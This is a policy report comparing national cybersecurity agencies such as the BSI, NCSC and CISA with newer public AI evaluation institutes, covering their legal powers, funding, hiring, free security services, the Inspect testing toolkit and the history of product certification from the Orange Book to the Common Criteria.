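# What National Cybersecurity Agencies Can Teach Public AI Evaluation Institutions

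## The cybersecurity agencies and the new AI evaluation bodies

A national cybersecurity agency is a government body that helps protect a country's computer systems, most of which run on hardware and software from private companies. It tests some of those products, warns people about flaws in them, and advises government and business on what to do. Three of the best-known are Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

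Since 2023, several governments have also set up AI evaluation bodies, which test advanced AI models for weak safeguards and for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. All of these bodies are young and most are small. The BSI has been judging other people's technology for more than three decades, and the new bodies can study its successes and failures and those of its counterparts.

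### Three cybersecurity agencies

The BSI is the oldest of the three and grew out of a central cipher office that West Germany opened in 1959 under its foreign intelligence service. According to the Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher machines, that office took a new name in 1989 that included "security in information technology", and split into two bodies in 1991. One of them, the BSI, began work under the Interior Ministry on 1 January 1991. Despite its intelligence origins, the BSI had a strikingly open brief, which it traces to a government plan of July 1989 to tell everyone affected about the risks of information technology and possible protections. The BSI's *organisational overview* puts its staff at around 1,650 and its headquarters in Bonn. The agency sets minimum security standards that the federal administration must follow, collects the administration's reports of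 security incidents, and certifies products.

Britain's NCSC opened in 2016 as part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications, and it remains there. It took over the work of GCHQ's defensive arm, which had long protected the government's own communications, and absorbed several smaller government units. It publishes guidance for everyone from ministries to small firms and helps the victims of serious attacks. It is not a regulator, and other authorities impose any fines that British law allows for poor security.

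Congress created CISA in 2018 by turning a directorate of the Department of Homeland Security into an agency, so its roots lie in civil protection more than in espionage. It looks after the networks of civilian federal agencies and supports the operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, banks and utilities. Its strongest tool is the Binding Operational Directive, an order that civilian federal agencies must obey. President Trump used this tool in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave CISA 30 days to issue directives that would speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. The directives do not bind private companies, which CISA mostly has to persuade.

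### Five AI evaluation bodies

The UK founded the first of the new institutions, the AI Safety Institute, in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has priority access to leading models and over 100 technical staff, including some who held senior roles at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) puts its annual funding at £66 million. AISI cannot make a company strengthen a safeguard or delay a release.

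Its US counterpart is much smaller and has had three names. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and most writing about it still uses that name. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has stayed within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) throughout. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security (chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons), and assessing foreign models.

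ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives CAISI's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. In June 2026, a House of Representatives committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" for the centre's many responsibilities. He proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it and left the figure to be decided later.

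US agencies other than CAISI also judge AI models. Trump's Executive Order 14409 gave security agencies the leading role in testing models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US counterpart of GCHQ, consults CISA and others, then decides which models are strong enough at cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury, the NSA and CISA are jointly responsible for the classified tests behind that decision, in consultation with NIST. Developers take part voluntarily, and by its own terms the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. Critics doubt how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system, and the administration had still not published its details by mid-October.

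Germany came to the field late. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up the AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI), after an American model had alarmed officials that spring. Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model could find vulnerabilities in operating systems and had held back its release. Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* reports that the German government could not get access to the model at first.

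DE-AISI sits in Berlin and so far consists of a "nucleus" of existing staff. The BSI covers security, and the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) covers safety, meaning keeping models from harming people. The government describes the institute as non-regulatory, though both parent agencies have enforcement powers. The Federal Network Agency became Germany's market surveillance authority for the EU AI Act only on 29 July 2026 (Bundesnetzagentur 2026). Pralle and colleagues worry that developers will hesitate to share secrets with an institute so close to regulators. The government has not settled DE-AISI's permanent legal form.

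*What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) as a grouping of four existing organisations with expertise in cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation. INESIA has no legal personality of its own.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of the five that both evaluates and enforces. Under the AI Act, it supervises the makers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

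| Institution | Parent body | Legal basis | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI | German Interior Ministry | BSI Act | Binding minimum standards for the federal administration; some enforcement powers over companies |
| NCSC | GCHQ | No statute of its own; works under GCHQ's | Advice and assistance |
| CISA | US Department of Homeland Security | Act of Congress, 2018 | Binding directives to civilian federal agencies; few powers over companies |
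| AISI | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No statute of its own | None over developers |
| CAISI | NIST, US Commerce Department | No statute when a House committee backed one in June 2026 | Voluntary agreements |
| DE-AISI | German digital and interior ministries | Decision of the National Security Council; legal form open | None; non-regulatory |
| INESIA | Four existing French organisations | No separate legal entity | None of its own |
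| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU AI Act | Evaluation and enforcement for general-purpose models |

The two groups overlap more than the table shows. The BSI supplies half of DE-AISI's core, France included cybersecurity expertise in INESIA from the start, and CISA takes part in the American tests. The BSI was also working on AI before DE-AISI existed, including through a yearly workshop it runs with Germany's technical inspection associations and a Fraunhofer research institute on whether AI systems can be audited.

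### Five terms, with a car as the example

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended. It is like a fault in a car lock that lets the key to a neighbour's car open the door. The lock works normally with the owner's key, so the owner has no reason to suspect a problem until somebody tries a different key.

Evaluation means testing a product and reporting what happened. The AP report on CAISI gives the crash test as an everyday example. The US road safety agency puts dummies in cars, runs the cars into walls and measures what happens to the dummies. Deciding whether the car is safe enough is a separate step, which requires someone to set a standard first.

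Certification is a formal statement by a responsible body that a product met stated requirements when evaluated. Many countries, for example, require a roadworthiness certificate for older cars. It shows that the brakes passed on the day of the inspection, but little about their condition six months later. AISI and CAISI evaluate models but do not certify them.

Accreditation is one level higher, where an authority confirms that a laboratory is competent to do the testing, much as a garage needs official approval before it may inspect cars. If any garage could issue inspection certificates, they would be worth very little.

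In pre-deployment access, a developer lets an evaluator examine a model before releasing it. Wählisch sees AI institutes as under pressure because they need this access for their tests and could lose it by criticising a company too forcefully. The American scheme gives evaluators up to 30 days of access before the developer shows the model to other trusted partners.

### Why compare them, and where the comparison may fail

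Both groups of institutions evaluate private technology that keeps changing. A security laboratory may finish evaluating one version of a product after the maker has shipped the next, and AI changes even faster. The AI Security Institute tested how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, lag behind the best closed models at cyber tasks. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. An evaluator's finding that only a few closed models can perform a dangerous task may therefore be out of date within half a year.

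Both kinds of institution also depend on the companies whose products they examine. Outsiders can find many flaws, but the people who built a product know where it is weak, and usually only they can repair it. CAISI's dependence is formal because it works on unreleased models under agreements that companies are free to decline. Anthropic and OpenAI signed early agreements, and Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports three more. Shortly before Executive Order 14409, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration had no authority to require such vetting, and they recommended voluntary vetting through CAISI's and CISA's existing tools.

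The evaluation bodies also recruit from the same small pool as the companies they examine. Pay for AI safety specialists rose by 45 per cent after 2023, according to an industry report that Pralle and colleagues cite. AISI can pay more than the rest of the British civil service. A German rule forbids most federally funded bodies to pay their staff more than comparable federal employees, which is one reason Pralle and colleagues suggest making DE-AISI a state-owned company with an exemption. Obernolte also proposed, then withdrew, an amendment to lift the American bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" that CAISI could hire.

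These likenesses make the comparison worth attempting. Three differences could spoil it.

An AI model has no complete specification. The maker of a firewall, a device that filters network traffic, can write down what it must let through and what it must block, and a laboratory can check the device against that document. Nobody can write such a document for a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given time. Its developer trains it on huge amounts of data instead of programming its answers line by line, and its users put it to work on things that nobody listed in advance. An evaluator who gets a model to plan a cyberattack has shown that it can, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt or better tools might have brought the ability out. Although the firewall's laboratory has a document to start from, the difference is partly a matter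 of degree, since flaws in ordinary software also tend to lie in behaviour that the specification leaves out.

Developers often cannot patch a model at a single point. A typical software vulnerability sits in identifiable lines of code, which the maker can rewrite and send out as an update. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical parameters acting together. The developer can train the model further or put filters around it, but either measure may stop one version of a harmful request and let a rephrased one through, and further training can disturb behaviour that was fine before. If the model is open-weight, nobody can recall the copies already on other people's machines. A closed model runs on the developer's own servers, so the company can apply any remedy for every user at once, whereas the owners of a faulty router may take years to install an update.

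The last difference is that a few firms control access. Security researchers can buy a router and take it apart without permission. A closed frontier model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders cannot buy access before release, so even the government of a large country can have to wait for the developer to grant it access, as Germany did with Mythos. Open-weight models are the exception because anyone can download them. CAISI, for example, published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. But on AISI's figures, an evaluator who worked only with open models would be studying cyber capabilities that the leading companies had released four to seven months earlier.

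## How an agency earns technical authority

Although the NCSC cannot fine anyone for ignoring its advice, British ministries and company boards do much of what it recommends. The agency has technical authority, which means that others act on its technical judgment because of its standing, whether or not the law requires them to. An evaluation body with no powers over developers, such as AISI, has to acquire similar authority.

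The NCSC's technical authority began with skilled staff. Hannigan (2019), who was director of GCHQ when the government planned the centre, recalls Prime Minister David Cameron remarking that many departments attended meetings after a cyber incident, but most of the questions went to GCHQ. Its staff understood the technology and had secret data other departments lacked. The NCSC had about 740 people by 2019, and they kept their knowledge current through hands-on work. Its first director of incident response handled around 600 incidents in a year, more than the founders had expected.

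Outsiders can use this kind of experience only once somebody turns it into guidance they can follow. The British government's *10 Steps to Cyber Security*, which predates the NCSC, gave company boards a short list of measures, such as installing security patches and limiting the number of privileged accounts. It treated cyber attacks as a risk that directors could manage like any other, at a time when most left the subject to the IT department. Guidance is also more useful when it comes from one place. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, complained to Hannigan that industry was getting advice from too many parts of government, and this was one of the reasons for creating a single centre.

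Free services give people a reason to deal with the agency before anything has gone wrong. The agency's authority then depends largely on whether organisations with power of their own adopt its advice. The UK's data protection regulator can fine a company that fails to take reasonable steps to secure personal data, and the NCSC helps the regulator judge what is reasonable. This gives companies a financial reason to follow the NCSC's guidance. Buyers can have the same effect. The Ministry of Justice, on its *Web Check* page, tells anyone running a website on its behalf to register the site with a free NCSC scanner. Insurers have an interest too, since firms that adopt the NCSC's Cyber Essentials scheme are 92 per cent less likely to make a claim, according to NCSC (2024).

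An agency's reputation grows out of all this and makes its next piece of advice easier to spread. When the NCSC tested a simple vulnerability checker with small organisations, it found that many had little confidence in commercial products because no authority had told them which ones were good. They were keen for the government to provide a tool. The NCSC did this research itself, so the findings call for some caution.

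The NCSC inherited GCHQ's name, and Hannigan reports that industry backed the arrangement despite Edward Snowden's revelations about GCHQ's surveillance. He also describes resisting suggestions that the NCSC become a regulator, because companies share less with an organisation that might punish them. AISI and DE-AISI have copied this non-regulatory design, but neither has a century-old intelligence agency behind it.

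### IT-Grundschutz

The BSI's best-known guidance is IT-Grundschutz, roughly "baseline IT protection", a catalogue of security measures that any organisation can adopt. Most offices run similar servers, laptops and networks, so they need not work out the protection for each one from scratch. An organisation lists its systems, decides how much protection each needs, matches them to the catalogue's "building blocks" and carries out the requirements in each block. Orbiq, a software vendor, describes several levels of protection, including "standard protection", which covers the basic and standard requirements of every relevant block and can lead to a certificate, and "core protection", which concentrates on the most critical assets.

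Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes the catalogue as more prescriptive than standards that only require organisations to manage their risks, and notes that the public sector and regulated industries often use it. Detailed requirements create a lot of paperwork, but they also make auditing easier, because two auditors with the same list should reach similar verdicts on the same server room. The BSI has also tied its catalogue to ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, so an organisation that follows the German method can obtain a certificate that refers to a standard its foreign customers know.

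The BSI issued one such certificate to plusserver, a German hosting company. According to the BSI's report (2026), it covers only the company's data centres and network connections for cloud, hosting and colocation services. The report's serial number is 0753, which suggests that the BSI has issued hundreds of these certificates, though fewer will be valid today. That is a modest total for a country of Germany's size, but it understates the catalogue's influence because organisations can follow IT-Grundschutz without applying for a certificate.

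The law has added to the incentive. Operators of critical infrastructure have had to prove to the BSI that their systems are secure, and a voluntary ISO 27001 certificate can count towards that proof. The BSI's *Use of an existing ISO 27001 certificate as part of documentation* sets out the conditions. The certificate must cover the whole essential service, so a waterworks that had certified only its office network would not qualify. The operator must also have considered security with the aim of avoiding shortages for the population.

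The catalogue's detail is also its main weakness. KPMG's *Basic IT protection according to BSI standards* reports that many organisations fail to implement it because of sprawling systems, scarce resources and unclear responsibilities. KPMG sells help with this problem, but the complaint is plausible for such a demanding method. The catalogue is also slow to update. The BSI spent more than two years on a new version, Grundschutz++, while practitioners complained that they did not know when they could certify against it or what would happen to their personal qualifications. Puppe's *Grundschutz++* reports that the BSI has responded that certification will open on 1 January 2027, after retraining for consultants and lead auditors that starts on 1 November. Once a profession depends on an agency's guidance, the agency can no longer change it quickly. An AI evaluation body's subject changes every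 few months, so a catalogue this detailed could be out of date before auditors had finished their training.

### Active Cyber Defence

The NCSC provided some protection itself as well as issuing guidance. Its Active Cyber Defence programme, devised by Ian Levy, later the centre's technical director, has offered free services since 2016 to counter the crude, high-volume attacks that hit ordinary people. Other parts of the agency deal with sophisticated espionage.

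The takedown service targets malicious websites, such as phishing sites that imitate a bank or ministry to collect passwords. A contractor, Netcraft, finds the sites and notifies the companies that host them, which can then remove them. Professional Security reports that in the programme's first year, the typical lifetime of a site imitating the British government fell from 42 hours to ten. HSToday reports that by the time of the NCSC's 2025 annual review, the service was removing 1.2 million phishing campaigns a year, half of them within an hour.

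It is much harder to say how much harm this prevented. *Active Cyber Defence*, the NCSC's report on the programme's sixth year, gives 2.7 million campaigns removed in 2021 and 1.8 million in 2022. Most of the fall was in extortion emails and cryptocurrency scams, and the NCSC suggests that quick removal may have made them less profitable. That could well be right, but the number of takedowns cannot be used to judge whether the service works if a rise counts as evidence of hard work and a fall as evidence of deterrence.

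The UK's share of the world's phishing sites is a better measure. It fell from 5.3 per cent in June 2016 to 3.1 per cent in November 2017 and 1.7 per cent in December 2022. The NCSC wrote that it "cannot directly attribute" this trend to its takedowns. Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) credits them with contributing to the fall, but Netcraft is describing its own product. Even if takedowns caused the whole fall, criminals may have moved their sites to foreign servers, where British victims can reach them just as easily. A country's share can also shrink because phishing grows elsewhere, although the number of phishing attacks hosted on British servers also fell, by almost a third between 2021 and 2022.

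The results for email are clearer because the mechanism is more direct. Anyone can send an email that appears to come from a government address. The DMARC standard lets the owner of an internet domain publish instructions for handling messages that use its name but fail an authenticity check. A strict policy tells the recipient's mail system to quarantine or reject them. The NCSC's Mail Check service helped public bodies, schools and charities set up DMARC, and the programme report tracks how many adopted a strict policy.

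| Organisations | December 2021 | December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Central government departments | 91% | 100% |
| Central government's arm's-length bodies | 60% | 71% |
| NHS trusts and central health bodies | 35% | 42% |
| Universities | 23% | 29% |
| Schools (sample of 1,000 in England) | 6% | 9% |
| 3,000 largest charities | 13% | 17% |

In one 30-day period, fraudsters sent 83 million emails in the name of ministerial departments, and strict DMARC policies blocked 99.6 per cent of them. In the health sector, where fewer organisations had adopted such a policy, the figure was 25 per cent. The number of blocked emails is about the closest the programme gets to a measured benefit, but it is not a count of frauds prevented. Most recipients would have ignored the message, and a determined fraudster can register a similar-looking address, which DMARC does not block.

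In the same report, 41 per cent of schools using Mail Check had a strict policy, against 9 per cent in the general sample. Schools that sign up for a security service are probably more careful to begin with, so the gap overstates what the service achieved. A better test would offer the service to a random half of the schools first and compare the two halves a year later. Netcraft and the NCSC seem to be moving towards such tests. They planned to present an experimental design for a newer service, which warns system owners about vulnerabilities, at a conference in 2026.

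Larger numbers tend to be less informative. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's Cyber Service for Telcos Blocks One Billion Malicious Site Attempts* reports that the service reached this total in under a year, but one infected computer can try to reach the same site thousands of times. The public sent the NCSC 7.1 million suspicious emails in 2022, a third more than the year before, but takedowns from these reports did not rise with them because Netcraft had usually found the sites already.

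*UK Active Cyber Defence* (Stevens, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), an independent evaluation, found only "initial indications" that the programme had reduced low-level cybercrime against government agencies and their users. RUSI, a defence think tank, pointed out that the NCSC's 2025 review recorded a 50 per cent rise in "highly significant" incidents. Active Cyber Defence was never meant to stop most of these, so the rise does not mean the programme failed. But good takedown figures are not evidence that a country is safe from its worst attackers.

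The NCSC published most of the data behind these criticisms. Levy had promised to do so, according to Computer Weekly, and Stevens and colleagues thought the agency had little choice. It could not compel anyone to use its services and it belonged to an intelligence agency, so it had to persuade people with open reporting. AI evaluation bodies are in much the same position and could copy the NCSC's habit of publishing disappointing figures next to good ones with almost no extra effort.

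Free services tie up skilled staff. In 2024, Whitehouse and Ellison's *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0* announced that the NCSC would provide only what the market could not, and try to hand over most of its successful new services within three years. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Set to Retire Web Check and Mail Check Tools* gives 31 March 2026 as the end date for both tools. An organisation that has written such a service into its rules, as the Ministry of Justice did, has to find a replacement when the service ends.

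### Paying for AI expertise

AISI's first problem was hiring. The British civil service normally has to recruit through open competition, while leading AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution. From 2024, AISI could fill certain types of role without open competition, provided that it put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and reported regularly on whom it hired. The commission was satisfied enough to raise AISI's quota and offer the arrangement to other organisations. But these appointments can be short. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's head of testing with a term of 24 months, which is a short time for building institutional memory.

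The AI Security Institute also offers its chief research officer more than its director. Its *Chief Research Officer* advertisement lists a salary of £230,000 to £240,000 a year, while its *Director AISI* lists £100,000 to £162,500. The senior official in charge of AI across the parent department gets at most £174,000, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. The British government has evidently decided to pay more for scarce technical skill than for rank, which few civil services find easy.

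AISI's annual £66 million also comes with priority access to computing power, which its researchers need to run large tests. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October but gave no period for it, so the new annual budget is unclear. CAISI's $10 million looks very small beside either sum. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) had urged Congress to give the American institute a legal basis, adequate money and well-paid, nonpartisan experts. It cited a useful precedent from NIST, the institute's parent agency. Since 2017, NIST has tested face-recognition programs that developers submit voluntarily, and has ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. Buyers can use the rankings to compare products, so developers have a commercial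 reason to care about NIST's opinion.

In Germany, most proposals would give DE-AISI a budget close to the British level. Pralle and colleagues report figures from €60 million to at least €75 million a year. Funding alone would not exempt DE-AISI from the federal pay rule, but Germany has made an exception to it before. Its Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation, which funds risky research, may decide for itself to pay more where there are compelling reasons, and can carry over 30 per cent of its yearly allocation into later years. Bitkom, a digital industry association, wants similar freedom on pay for DE-AISI.

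Some German researchers worry more about fragmentation. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* presents a concept by researchers from several institutions, including the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. One of them, Kevin Baum, warns against building "another centre" and wants "a roof with interfaces" to AI developers, industry, standards bodies and authorities such as the BSI. Carney had much the same worry about British cybersecurity advice before the NCSC existed. DE-AISI's core is split between two agencies, and Germany has yet to settle which body industry should listen to.

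### Inspect, AISI's shared toolkit

AISI's nearest equivalent to the NCSC's free services is Inspect, a software toolkit for testing AI models. An evaluator writes a task, such as finding a planted flaw in a web server. Inspect runs the model through the task in several steps, inside a sealed-off environment if necessary, then scores the result and keeps a log so that other people can repeat the test on another model. AISI made the code public in May 2024. In the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, Ian Hogarth, then AISI's chair, said he hoped Inspect would become a "building block" for other institutes.

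Inspect has spread well. Later in 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) counted over 50 contributors to the code, including other government institutes and leading AI companies. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* puts the number above 240, with more than 200 ready-made evaluations in a companion library. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect. Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, abandoned its in-house software after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that would have taken months to build. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* also notes that the switch means less control over basic design decisions. AISI therefore gains some influence over how other evaluators work.

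Inspect has given AISI only part of the authority that the BSI gained from IT-Grundschutz. The BSI's catalogue contains a judgment about how much security is enough, and an organisation that wants the certificate has to accept that judgment. Inspect contains no such threshold, so METR can run its tests on Inspect and still disagree with AISI about whether a model is dangerous.

A shared testing tool makes such disagreements easier to resolve, since each side can rerun the other's test. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) argues that open code builds trust because independent researchers can review it. That is plausible, but the best evidence of Inspect's success comes from other evaluators, who were already inclined to take testing seriously. IT-Grundschutz and the NCSC's advice gained much of their influence from regulators and customers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in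 *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, propose a way to bring in customers. AISI would help set the requirements for firms that test AI for critical infrastructure, the national accreditation service would certify those that met them, and Inspect could become the industry's standard tool. They acknowledge that ministers would first have to widen AISI's remit.

AISI has also advised the top of government in a more traditional way, by writing to the prime minister. On 29 November 2026 it told Andy Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*), and his office published it that afternoon. When Burnham wanted to know about AI, he turned to AISI's experts, as Cameron's ministers had once turned to GCHQ's.

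### If developers withdraw their cooperation

AISI's experts are worth consulting partly because developers have agreed to show them models that the public has not seen. That makes their authority fragile. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI lost early access for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House intervened. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. A longer interruption would do more damage, because knowledge of frontier models becomes outdated within months and specialists who joined AISI to study them would have less reason to stay.

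Defenders of AISI's approach can reply that public tools and methods outlast any one relationship. No developer can take Inspect away, and outside contributors could maintain it if AISI lost interest. The Engineering Playbook explains how AISI isolates untrusted programs, manages its connections to developers' models and runs the largest open-weight ones, so another government could build a similar laboratory from it. The NCSC offers a precedent in Logging Made Easy, a free tool that helps small organisations record what happens on their Windows computers. The NCSC stopped supporting it in March 2023, and CISA took it over. The tool survived, but its users now look to CISA for advice about it.

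The reply is convincing about methods but less so about authority. With Inspect but no early access, AISI could still test any model on the market and any open-weight model, and its published results would help companies choose between them, but it could not tell a minister what next month's model will be able to do.

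## How product security certification works

Cybersecurity agencies have tested and certified products since the 1980s, whereas neither AISI nor CAISI certifies models. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Baker calls this kind of testing "at best a partial success" and thinks we may learn a lot from its history about how AI standards will fare.

### The Orange Book

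Certification began with a military problem. In the 1960s, the US armed forces could protect secrets on a computer by locking the computer in a vault, but by 1970 they were planning to buy machines that many people would use at once through terminals. The Air Force's airlift command, for example, mostly ran unclassified cargo and passenger flights but occasionally flew secret missions. It wanted to handle both on the same computers, which people without a security clearance would also use. A Defense Department task force advised that no existing technology could keep secrets safe in such a system.

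The US Department of Defense spent much of the 1970s paying contractors to develop secure systems, then decided to evaluate commercial products instead (Lipner, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, 2015). In August 1983 it published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover, which sorted products into seven classes.

| Class | Main requirement |
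|---|---|
| D | None; for products that reach no higher class |
| C1 | Users can control who has access to their files |
| C2 | Also keeps audit records and clears old data from storage before reuse |
| B1 | The system labels data by secrecy and enforces the labels itself |
| B2 | Also a search for hidden channels that could leak data, and severe penetration testing |
| B3 | A small, tamper-resistant security core that evaluators can analyse formally |
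| A1 | Mathematical verification of the design |

The step from C2 to B1 mattered most to the military. In a C2 system, a user with access to a secret file could copy it into an unclassified one, but a B1 system had to prevent this.

A new centre within the NSA carried out the evaluations, using government staff and experts from federally funded research centres. It expected vendors to get their existing products into C2 quickly and then work their way up through B1, which its staff called "training wheels". It was sure customers would want the stronger protection.

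IBM was one of the first vendors to be disappointed. A draft of the criteria had given its RACF security software as an example of a C2 product, but in 1984 the evaluators rated it C1. RACF lacked the control that clears old data from storage, which IBM's engineers thought would slow the system too much. The criteria stated that requirement, but other disputes were about what the text meant. A C2 system had to control access to "named objects", and vendors and evaluators argued over whether these included the channels that programs use to exchange messages. The final version of the criteria left out the draft's examples of real systems, so evaluators had to interpret each class without them. In 1988, one contributor to the online forum that evaluators shared with vendors defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

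The paperwork grew as well. The Orange Book required little documentation for C2 and B1, but evaluators insisted on design documents because they could not otherwise understand the products. Vendors hired people to write documents that their own developers did not need. Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter in a textbook on security engineering, adds that an evaluation could take two or three years, at the taxpayer's expense, so the products on the government's approved list were always obsolete.

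Vendors might have put up with all this if enough customers had wanted the results. But commercial customers had no use for secrecy labels, and even the government bought few of the stronger systems. A naval research project found that an email system built on the military's secrecy rules was almost unusable. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security system in 1990 for lack of a market. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, recalls working on a mail filter for military networks meant to reach A1. Its secure core alone took 211,000 hours of work. The NSA adopted the filter but was unwilling to pay for the evaluation, which nobody finished.

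The government then set a lower goal, and a 1987 policy with the slogan "C2 by '92" required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The number of completed evaluations rose to a peak of 17 in 1994, but vendors no longer began new systems intended for B2 and above. According to Lipner's figures, the centre completed 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, several of them on successive versions of one product.

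Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, because the government was too small a customer to change how vendors built their products. He reviewed the book before publication and later worked for Microsoft, so his view is closer to the vendors' than to the evaluators'. But 76 evaluations in 15 years is a poor result. The centre also accepted only American vendors, so European governments set up their own scheme, and a company that wanted to sell in both the United States and Europe had to go through two evaluations.

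### One firewall from claim to certificate

The Common Criteria ended this duplication. According to the BSI, they combine the Orange Book with its European and Canadian counterparts and became an international standard in December 1999. Vendors pay private laboratories to do most of the testing. They also have much more say over which security properties the laboratories examine. The certification of genuscreen 8.0, a firewall from the German company genua, shows how this works.

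genua first wrote a security target, a document that sets out what a product protects, against which threats and under what conditions. It described ten security functions, such as filtering traffic, keeping audit logs and installing patches. It also made ten assumptions, including that the machines would stand in a place that unauthorised people could not enter. The laboratory examines only what the target covers. The certification report by the BSI (2023) shows that genuscreen's target excluded the hardware, the underlying operating system, remote maintenance and encrypted connections to mobile devices.

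If every vendor writes its own target, customers will struggle to compare two firewalls. A protection profile solves this by setting common requirements for a class of products. Anderson mentions profiles for smartcards, voting machines and the transponders that record when someone last emptied a waste bin. Using a profile is optional, and genua did not use one.

genua then hired secuvera, a laboratory that the BSI recognises as competent to evaluate products. Vendors pay their own examiners, which is an obvious weakness of the system. secuvera repeated a sample of genua's tests on real machines, analysed the source code and then tried to defeat the firewall. It tampered with the installation and the start-up process, attacked over the network and tried the special operating modes. No attack within reach of a moderately capable attacker succeeded, provided the customer followed all of genua's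 operating instructions.

The BSI follows each evaluation, approves the laboratory's reports and compares them with reports from other cases, so that a pass means the same at every laboratory. The security industry platform it-sa 365 describes this as a "three-party principle" that keeps the procedure independent.

secuvera finished on 30 March 2023 and the BSI issued the certificate a week later, with a validity of five years. It covers one version of the software in one configuration. The report includes digital fingerprints of the files, which customers can use to check that they have received that version. The BSI adds that the certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty, and that nobody rated the strength of the encryption algorithms. If anyone finds a vulnerability later, genua must inform the BSI immediately.

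The certificate is recognized at a lower level outside Europe. It is at EAL4, the fourth of seven assurance levels, and European countries that have signed a mutual recognition agreement accept it at that level. The worldwide agreement is stricter. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products* (2024), its members treat any certificate above EAL2 as EAL2 unless the product follows a jointly developed protection profile. In 2006, they still accepted each other's certificates up to EAL4.

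genua meanwhile went on patching its firewall, and by autumn 2023 the current software was four patch levels ahead of the certified version. BSI's *Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report* (2023) describes what happened next. genua analysed the changes and explained how each one affected security. secuvera repeated some of its tests, looked for newly known vulnerabilities and attempted some further attacks. On 17 November the BSI confirmed that its original statement still held.

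Until then, customers had to choose between a certified version without the latest security patches and a patched version without a certificate. The BSI advises customers in this position to ask the vendor for a new certification and weigh the risks themselves in the meantime. It has tried to shorten the wait. Bundesdruckerei's *Unique Worldwide* (2021), a press release from genua's parent company, reports that the BSI accepted a patch management component as part of a certification for the first time that year. genuscreen's update went through a shortened procedure based on this component, but more than three months still passed between genua's analysis of the changes and the BSI's confirmation.

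### What the seven levels measure

Assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7 and indicate how deeply the laboratory examined the product. At EAL1, the laboratory only has to test that the security functions work. Higher levels require more evidence about the product's design and the developer's practices, and a more thorough search for vulnerabilities. At EAL7, the developer must also supply a mathematically verified design. A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means the evaluation included requirements beyond those of its level.

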